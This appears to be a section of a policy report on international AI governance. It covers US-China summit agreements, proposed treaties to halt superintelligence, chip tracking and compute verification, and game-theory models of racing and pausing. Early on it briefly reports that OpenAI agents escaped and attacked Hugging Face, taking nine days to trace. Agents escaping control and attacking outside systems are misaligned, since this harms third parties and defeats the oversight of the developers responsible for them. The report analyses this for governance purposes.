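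The two governments' accounts of the next summit, in Washington in September, largely agree. According to the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed on a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry described the same two measures, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The main difference is that the White House account uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither account includes a commitment by either country to limit its research or let the other examine it.

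The leaders also described their positions differently. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). The two statements are compatible, but Xi's does not confirm Trump's claim that China agreed.

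Reporters and analysts have had to guess how the channel would work. Some compared it to the Cold War telephone link between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on one possible use. If American agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure by accident, Washington would need a way to assure Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack.

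Such a call would be useful only if officials knew what had happened. OpenAI took nine days to trace the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and until then an American official could have offered little more than a denial. A hotline between governments would therefore work much better if both also required their developers to detect and report escapes quickly.

### The Shenzhen meeting

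Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries had opposed the new American rule on rented chips, announced three days earlier.

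Bessent made the most specific American claim, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement goes further than the one reached in Lima on nuclear weapons, but without a text nobody can tell which decisions it covers. Outside observers would also find it very hard to check whether a commander had considered a machine's advice or simply approved it.

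At the regional summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that AI was "almost completely good" but needed careful watching, and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* described this as a disagreement with Xi over how to govern AI, and predicted that the two sides would settle details of the incident channel within days. Neither government appears to have published those details by early December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

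### The G20 in Miami

The leaders of the G20 meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). There was therefore no result to report in early December. A White House official said at the start of September that the United States, as host, would ask members not to create new institutions for governing AI, Stan reported. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

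The G20 could not set up a regulator with power over companies even if its members wanted one, because it cannot compel anyone. Its agreed wording still matters a little, since ministers cite it when they defend their laws at home. The host strongly influences the agenda. The American programme for Miami treats AI mainly as a source of innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, and puts deregulation first. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to put AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

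## Proposed treaties and how compliance could be verified

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several kinds of international authority over frontier AI, but none of the proposals has become a treaty. The mildest would certify countries that regulate AI adequately, and the strictest would stop most frontier research, possibly for decades. Governments that distrust each other would probably accept such limits only if they could catch cheating. Inspectors could find large data centres and count new chips fairly well, but nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a few researchers are working on a forbidden idea.

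### Certifying countries

In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would set minimum standards for civilian AI and check whether each country's own regulator enforced them. Members would refuse imports from uncertified countries if the producers had used AI, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

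Civil aviation already works roughly this way. In 2021 American officials found that Mexico's aviation regulator fell short of international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the country regained its rating in 2023. Mexico ran its own regulator throughout, but the limit on new routes gave it a financial reason to improve it.

The penalty would be harder to apply to AI than to aviation. An aircraft lands at a known airport, but a customs officer cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped design a pair of shoes. The threat would also be weakest against the United States and China, because few countries could afford to stop trading with either.

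Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to use a more direct penalty. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), these countries would open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. Officials would then need to check a few large companies instead of every imported product. LaForge and Orr hope for a common plan by the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

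### An inspectorate or a joint laboratory

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how developers deploy their systems. PYMNTS reports that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency.

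The nuclear comparison has limits. The five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons and the IAEA mainly inspects everyone else, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to start with the countries furthest ahead. The IAEA also missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991 because its inspectors mostly visited sites that Iraq declared. It later gained wider rights of access, but only in countries that agree to them.

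A joint laboratory would replace competing projects with one that governments own together. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, whose members would ban the development of advanced AI everywhere else. The United States made a similar offer for atomic energy in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working.

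A single laboratory would remove the pressure to race, but its members would still have to find and stop secret rivals, so it would need as much verification as an inspectorate. It would also give enormous power to whoever ran it, and one theft could expose all its work.

### Calls for restraint and a halt

Some lawyers think the law can constrain frontier work without a joint laboratory. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, called for urgent international legal efforts after technology executives warned of the dangers that September. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that states can constrain both development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. The companion article, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*,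 presents mutual restraint as the rational choice for both countries. Their model would likely work better for limits on large training runs, which leave physical traces, than for limits on new algorithms, which leave almost none.

Others want frontier development to stop. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but they did not. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supported it.

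Tens of thousands of people signed the 2025 statement. Miotti noted in Persuasion that they included Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who once led the American military. This range suggests that the idea appeals across party lines. But the statement did not define the forbidden work or say who would enforce the ban, so people could sign it while disagreeing about both.

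### The draft agreement of 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) fills in those details with a proposed treaty of 15 articles. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2008, the institute's co-founder Yudkowsky dismissed strategies that need everyone's cooperation, but the four authors now think that only a halt covering every country would be safe. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

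Under Article I, each country promises not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone on its territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its compute limits as an attempt to build it.

Article III puts an Executive Council in charge. The council initially consists of the United States and China, which must agree on every decision. A technical body runs the system from day to day. Its director can change the compute limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

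Article IV sets the limits on training. The costs below use the October 2026 transaction price for H100 chips and the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.

| Training compute | Rule | Approximate cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Under $19,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report the code and data in advance, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site | $19,000 to $1.9 million |
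| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exception | Over $1.9 million |

The ban would begin at a hundredth of the American reporting threshold and would have stopped DeepSeek from training V3. Many university projects would need approval from two countries that are foreign policy rivals. Scher and colleagues chose such low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model and because better algorithms keep increasing what developers can achieve with the same amount of computation. Developers could continue running existing models, including the 50 to 100 that exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, but could not train them further using more than 10^23 FLOP.

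Article V covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to move these clusters into declared facilities, or declare the buildings they already occupy, and to register each cluster's location, chip types and quantities. They would have to update the register every 90 days and get approval to move chips. Companies could still own the chips and use them remotely.

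Article VI requires officials to follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, and Article VII lets inspectors monitor their use there. If the technical body cannot verify what a cluster is doing, the owner must switch it off.

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or undermine the inspections. The restrictions cover work on better training methods, ways to train across scattered sites, and faster AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this research and supervise the rest. Under Article IX, a national agency in each country would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations.

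Under Article X, a country that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, up to 20 times a year. But the council decides by consensus, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues' proposal also relies on the two powers watching each other with their own spies and satellites.

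Under Article XI, an accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Article XII then allows sanctions, cyber-attacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

Countries that never joined could also face these strikes. Members would not sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines, but would still let them rent monitored chips in member countries. Scher and colleagues base the use of force partly on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. This is legally doubtful, since the Charter mentions self-defence against an armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack. The threat might deter a small country, but carrying it out against a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to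 prevent.

Under Article XIII, the technical body tests permitted models to see whether the limits need to change. Article XIV lets the council amend the treaty without a vote by the other members. Article XV makes the treaty permanent but allows a country to leave with 12 months' notice. During those 12 months, the country must give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable.

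Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for this treaty, and they outline a slower route. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations, then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026 covers a small part of the second stage.

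### Counting chips and finding data centres

Verification would start at the chip factories because there are few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that most AI chips are made with one generation of TSMC's manufacturing technology, probably at only two or three plants. Two or three companies also dominate production of the fast memory these chips need. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of former missile factories and could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles leaving them. Inspectors at a chip plant would need better access because different chips look much alike from the outside.

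The inspectors would then compare production with the registers. Suppose factories make a million chips in three months. Data centres register 985,000 of them, 10,000 are in transit and inspectors have watched 3,000 being destroyed. The other 2,000 are missing. At the optimistic speed Scher and colleagues assume, 2,000 H100s could complete a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in about six days, so even a 0.2 per cent discrepancy would matter.

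Chips already sold are a bigger problem. The draft's authors think smugglers may have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and those chips may appear in no sales record. The national tracking schemes proposed for export control would help mainly with future sales. For the existing stock, officials would combine compulsory declarations with suppliers' records, interviews and inspections. Scher and colleagues set deadlines according to the size of the cluster:

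| Cluster, in H100 equivalents | Time needed for 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for monitoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Officials would have to reach the smaller clusters at about the time a violator could finish a banned run. A run on the largest clusters could exceed the limit within hours, so governments would have to locate those clusters before the treaty took effect.

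Finding large data centres is feasible. Satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat of a site with 100,000 H100s. A government might disguise the site as an aluminium smelter, which uses comparable power, but inspectors could visit every smelter. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

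A country could therefore hide some chips, as critics object. The reply is that a few hidden clusters of 16 chips would take too long to do much damage. This is true only if the clusters cannot work together and algorithms do not improve much, which is why the draft also restricts research.

### Checking what the chips computed

A declared data centre could still carry out a forbidden training run. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, described a way to detect such runs without watching every chip all the time.

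1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that does not reveal the parameters.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the code and copies of the model saved along the way.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. The developer shows which declared training run produced each fingerprint.
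5. Inspectors repeat short pieces of that run on computers they trust and check that the results match.

Suppose a country has 500,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them, or 0.2 per cent, for a banned run. If inspectors read the records of 1,500 chips chosen at random, the probability that they include at least one of the guilty chips is

1 − 0.998^1500 ≈ 0.95.

The developer would then have a fingerprint that it could not explain. The calculation assumes that every chip used in the prohibited run recorded a fingerprint during the run and that nobody tampered with it.

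Existing chips are not secure enough to keep such records reliably against a determined government. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, with weaker ones available in months. The fifth step is also difficult because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, since chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. Inspectors must allow small differences without letting a cheat hide a different run.

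In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues recommended several overlapping methods of verifying compliance, so that if one failed, another might still catch a violation. Some methods use security features inside the chips, some use separate devices attached to them, and others depend on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues also warned that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the devices.

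Simpler measures could help in the meantime. Inspectors could insist on slow connections between chips, because chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one. A company could then run finished models for customers but would struggle to train large new ones. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) also points to research on verifying that chips run only approved models. If rivals trusted none of these methods, they could disconnect their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the income from running existing models.

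### Whistleblowers and spies

A secret project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, and any of them might report it. The draft treaty bans retaliation against them and offers asylum to them and their families. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects from offenders and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

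Rewards for whistleblowers would work best in countries where employees can safely contact an outsider. A government running a secret project could choose loyal staff, isolate them and threaten their relatives. Foreign intelligence agencies might still notice that well-known researchers had stopped publishing or moved to a military site. Such clues could justify an inspection, but a rival might invent them to get inside a sensitive building.

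### Limits on research

Compute limits alone would wear out. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve what now takes 10^26 after

ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

Barnett cites estimates of the yearly factor that range from three to 60. At 60, it would take about 13 months.

Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort devoted to frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10 per cent would stretch the 4.2 years to 42. A single major new idea could make that calculation wrong. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

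Small experiments are extremely hard to detect. Scher cites an earlier study which found that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. They took roughly 10^21 FLOP each, which would cost about $1,900 in chip time at the October 2026 price. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

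Researchers eventually need larger tests, because many ideas that work on a small model fail on a big one. Advancing frontier AI research also takes rare skills. Scher thinks the people who have them number in the thousands or tens of thousands, which is few enough for governments to interview many of them.

Scher lists 28 possible measures. Eight, including whistleblowing, search warrants and sting operations, are aimed at secret projects. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as existing AI companies. The other eight cover the use of declared chips and the spread of dangerous models and methods. He considers some of the 28 undeveloped or possibly undesirable.

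At a declared company, for example, resident auditors could watch daily work while an AI system checked the company's code for new training methods. It would report only suspected violations, to protect trade secrets. But employees might trick the system or keep the forbidden code on another computer. The company could also have five or more staff from different divisions sign statements that no banned research was under way, so several people would have to lie to hide it.

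Lie detectors are another proposed way to verify compliance, although scientists have not established that they work for screening. Scher thinks an unreliable signal could still prompt further investigation. But a false alarm could also ruin an innocent researcher's career, and thousands of tests would produce many of them.

AI systems may soon do much of the research. Officials could monitor those systems more closely than they could ethically monitor people. But a copy of a research system on a hidden computer has no colleagues who could report it, and officials cannot interview it. A ban that relies on watching human experts would then be much less useful.

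### Military secrets, concentrated power and lost benefits

Armies and intelligence agencies have their own data centres, some well above the 16-chip limit, and will not want foreign inspectors inside. The draft treaty allows less intrusive checks at such sites, with more automatic monitoring and fewer visits. Inspectors could measure electricity use and network traffic from outside, but they could not always tell AI training from a weapons simulation that way. Exempting military sites would give governments an obvious place to cheat. A workable treaty would probably have to let some inspectors in, and governments might refuse it for that reason alone.

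The authority could also abuse its powers. It would know where the world's AI chips were, could close data centres, and would help monitor scientists. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence would concentrate power much more, perhaps in one to ten people at a private company. They want the authority to have narrow legal powers, operate openly and be controlled by several countries. Yet their proposed council has two members, and every other country would have to follow rules it could not vote on. Adding members would make the system fairer but give more governments a veto.

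A halt would deprive patients and businesses of the benefits of better models. The draft permits specialised research in fields such as drug discovery and self-driving cars, sometimes above the compute limit, and lets people keep using existing general-purpose models. The halt would still delay any discovery that needs a more capable general model.

Whether delaying AI is worthwhile, given the medicines it might produce, depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. A long delay is easy to defend at that level of risk, but somebody who puts the risk at one in 10,000 could reasonably prefer to have the medicines sooner. These estimates are expert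 opinion, and no experiment can yet settle who is right.

### How a halt would end

Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had years of success, experts agreed that their methods worked, and governments could control misuse. They suggest that a globally monitored project might then continue the work. Such a project would resemble the joint laboratory.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a treaty could word such conditions. It reviews earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and finds none that specified when its work would be finished. Most only explain how a dissatisfied member can leave.

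A fixed expiry date is the easiest condition to verify because no one has to judge whether it has been met. But the danger may not have passed by then, and companies expecting the limits to end could prepare to race as soon as they do. A vote by an expert council would follow the risk more closely. However, governments might disagree with the experts, and companies would have billions of dollars at stake in the decision. The 2025 statement's demand for broad scientific consensus has the same weakness, because it does not specify who decides that a consensus exists.

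Finke recommends combining the approaches. The treaty would run for a fixed period, during which a new organisation, founded at the start, would work out the conditions for safe development. Negotiators could sign without first settling those conditions, the hardest question, but the organisation might not reach agreement before the period ends.

Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke proposes four months' notice, based on the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. The 2025 draft requires 12 months' notice and the surrender of the chips. A short notice period makes joining less risky but gives the other members little time to react when one withdraws.

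### Why restraint may become harder with delay

Barnett, who also helped write the 2025 draft, warns that the tools for a halt might no longer work by the time there is clearer evidence of danger, which a government might reasonably prefer to wait for. He describes 15 developments that could weaken these tools and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

He thinks progress in algorithms is almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make a published method secret again. The spread of chips is also difficult to undo. Most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, but the absolute number of chips elsewhere will probably grow. Better methods for training across scattered sites would let people combine clusters that are individually too small to need monitoring.

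Compliance would be hardest to verify if a dangerous model already existed. Training it might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips could run it. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that deleted its copy could not prove to a rival that no other copy remained, so officials would have to monitor how people used chips everywhere, including in small clusters.

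The August 2025 draft assumes that existing models are safe enough to keep running. It was written before Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws. If governments now judged some existing models too dangerous for unrestricted use, they would already need the more intrusive kind of monitoring.

Some obstacles on Barnett's list are political and easier to reverse, such as the influence of AI companies or a government's refusal to admit inspectors. A serious accident could change those attitudes quickly, but it would not help governments find chips that had already disappeared. Barnett therefore wants governments to take relatively cheap steps now that would keep a halt possible. Chip tracking is the clearest candidate, and governments that never want a halt could still use it against smuggling.

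## Explanations for the absence of world-wide control

Governments have made little progress even on less demanding steps towards control, such as tracking chips. The main explanations are rivalry between the leading countries, distrust, disagreement about the danger, commercial interest, and the difficulty of defining what to control. Each implies different behaviour by governments and companies, so the explanations can be partly tested against the record since 2023. Some people think the absence of world-wide control needs no explanation, because they consider such control a bad idea.

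### Rivalry and the race model

The most common explanation is that nobody wants to slow down while a competitor keeps going. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this into a small mathematical model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. It has three other variables:

- Capability, *c*, is a team's skill. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
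- Safety, *s*, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

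Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, μ is 2, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both begin with full precautions. If one team cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by about 0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.05, which raises its expected payoff by about 0.05. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it now has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to cut safety.

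With five teams, the same cut still gains about 0.05 but costs only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, because each team would have won only one time in five. The teams therefore keep cutting until

*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*) = 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4,

which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

Knowing more about rivals also raises the danger. If two teams know each other's capability, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. At enmity 1, a leader with a capability of 1.5 and a rival at 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. A leader who is at least 1 ahead can afford every precaution. The formulas in the paper give these average chances of disaster when μ is 2:

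| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Having more teams can improve the outcome if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because a strong and careful team is then more likely to win.

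The result about knowledge suggests a drawback to registers and inspections, since a public list showing that two developers were nearly level might encourage both to take risks. That is one more reason to keep such a list confidential. But the model doesn't include an agreement to limit the race, and the main purpose of inspections is to check that developers are keeping to one.

### When two rivals would keep a pause

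Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, does model an agreement. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers two countries that have paused frontier development, one of them six months behind the other. Finke cites an estimate that China is about seven months behind the United States, so the assumption is reasonable. Either country can secretly resume. In Gan's example, each country's payoffs are:

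| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country's payoff combines the value of surviving, the value of controlling the technology, the cost of development and the chance of catastrophe, which is 10 per cent if both countries pause and 40 per cent if both advance. Each country gets a higher payoff by advancing, whatever the other does. Without monitoring, both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although they would get 2.5 each if both paused.

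Monitoring can change this. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country resumes too, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches

(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32 per cent.

So fairly weak monitoring can deter cheating, although a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

"In time" means before the follower overtakes the paused leader, which would take 12 months at the start of the pause. Suppose inspectors would detect cheating at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The chance of a finding within *w* months is 1 − exp(−*mw*), which reaches 32 per cent when *mw* is 0.383. Monitoring at that rate costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than 1.5, its gain from pausing instead of racing. Both conditions hold only if

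0.383 ÷ *w* ≤ 1.5 ÷ 27, or *w* ≥ 6.89 months.

The time available shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Compute doubles every six months in the example, so a secret project that starts later runs faster. The follower would need 8.6 months to catch up if it started a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. This catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on adequate monitoring costs more than the pause is worth.

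That date depends heavily on Gan's assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause cannot begin |
| A country needs two months to restart its own programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
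| The follower has as much compute as the leader | The pause cannot begin |

Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast, and Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The more useful finding is that a pause gets harder to sustain as chip stocks grow, even if nobody cheats. A treaty that also froze those stocks would remove this problem. Even when a pause could hold, two governments may race if each expects the other to cheat.

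Both models assume that advanced AI is a huge prize, that each team or country acts as a single calculating decision-maker, and that the competitors agree on the odds of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that precautions always slow development. Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that governments prefer a mutual pause to a race.

Rivalry between the leading countries explains only part of American policy. Rivals would limit each other and refuse limits on themselves, and the United States does restrict China's access to chips and reject international control. But rivals would also accept rules that barely slow them, such as reporting training runs, and the United States dropped its reporting requirement in 2025. OpenAI also shelved a new model in September 2026 with competitors close behind it, which is more caution than rivalry alone would suggest.

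Rivalry gives governments a reason not to act alone. In Gan's simulations, a cap on monthly risk in the leading country raised the world-wide chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because it let a less careful country catch up at the most dangerous stage.

### Distrust and the Baruch Plan

The closest historical precedent is the 1946 attempt to put atomic energy under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines why it failed.

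The first version, the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, came from a group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The group thought inspections alone would not be enough, so it wanted a UN authority to own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. The authority would spread the plants among several countries so that no country would gain too much if the system collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan depended more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

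President Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan at the UN. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union proposed that the Americans first destroy their bombs, within three months. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

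Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Two of them apply directly to AI. First, any plan had to proceed in stages, and each stage favoured one side. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its scientific progress and its uranium supplies, both secret, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal them first. Second, inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where the Soviet Union was weak. Inspecting military data centres under an AI treaty would raise the same problem.

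American overconfidence also contributed. General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Officials who expected a long monopoly saw little reason to give it up, and the Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most of them. Confidence may have a different effect on AI policy now. In an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Trump's belief in an American lead gives him more room to hold talks on AI. Holding talks is, however, a much smaller concession than giving up a monopoly.

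Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons AI would be harder to control than atomic energy was. Private companies develop it, it is already valuable throughout the economy, and its risks are harder to see. More nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate, but there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. AI would be easier to control in one respect, because the great powers now know much more about each other than they did in 1946.

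Distrust delayed nuclear agreements but did not prevent them permanently. The forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan* recounts that the UN dissolved its atomic commission in 1952 and that a much weaker agency, the IAEA, began work in 1957. By 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union, still adversaries, were willing to admit each other's inspectors to missile sites. Distrust also cannot explain why allies such as the United States, Britain and Japan have no right to demand models from each other's developers.

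### Disagreement about the danger

Governments accept intrusive inspections when they believe the alternative is terrible. Finke argues that they accepted nuclear inspections because they held this belief strongly, and notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. No American or Chinese leader has publicly given a comparable figure for AI.

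Doubt about the danger also weakens Gan's agreement. When Gan replaces the example's risks with those from a simulation in which unrestrained development has a 25 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the pause can hold only to month 0.1, because avoiding a race is worth less. Greater fear can also make agreement harder. At 75 per cent, the pause cannot hold before month 6.1, because a country that caught another cheating would be too afraid of a race to resume its own programme, so its threat to do so would not be credible. By month 10.4, monitoring has become too expensive for the pause to hold.

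The record fits this explanation fairly well. The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration acknowledged possible catastrophic harm, but signing did not require them to do anything. Since then Trump has called AI almost completely good, and the leaders most alarmed by it generally govern countries without frontier developers.

The American public is more worried about AI than its government is. Gallup found that 80 per cent of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In a later CNBC survey, 52 per cent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed rules, and 32 per cent did not (UA.News, *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*). A lack of public support therefore cannot explain why Congress has not acted. However,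 voters may care more about other issues, and the CNBC question concerned a pause until Congress passed rules, not an international treaty.

### Commercial interest and election money

Frontier developers and chipmakers could lose a great deal under strict rules. Nvidia lobbied successfully against the Gain AI Act, industry protests helped end the AI Diffusion Rule, and New York reduced the fines in its RAISE Act before the law took effect.

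In August 2025 technology investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. It has received $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The network supports one national AI framework instead of separate state laws. Gold notes that Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to oppose state regulation.

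The network's main target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. One advertisement claimed that he would empower "dysfunctional bureaucrats" and "crush innovation", according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Bores lost the Democratic primary with 35 per cent of the vote to the winner's 39.

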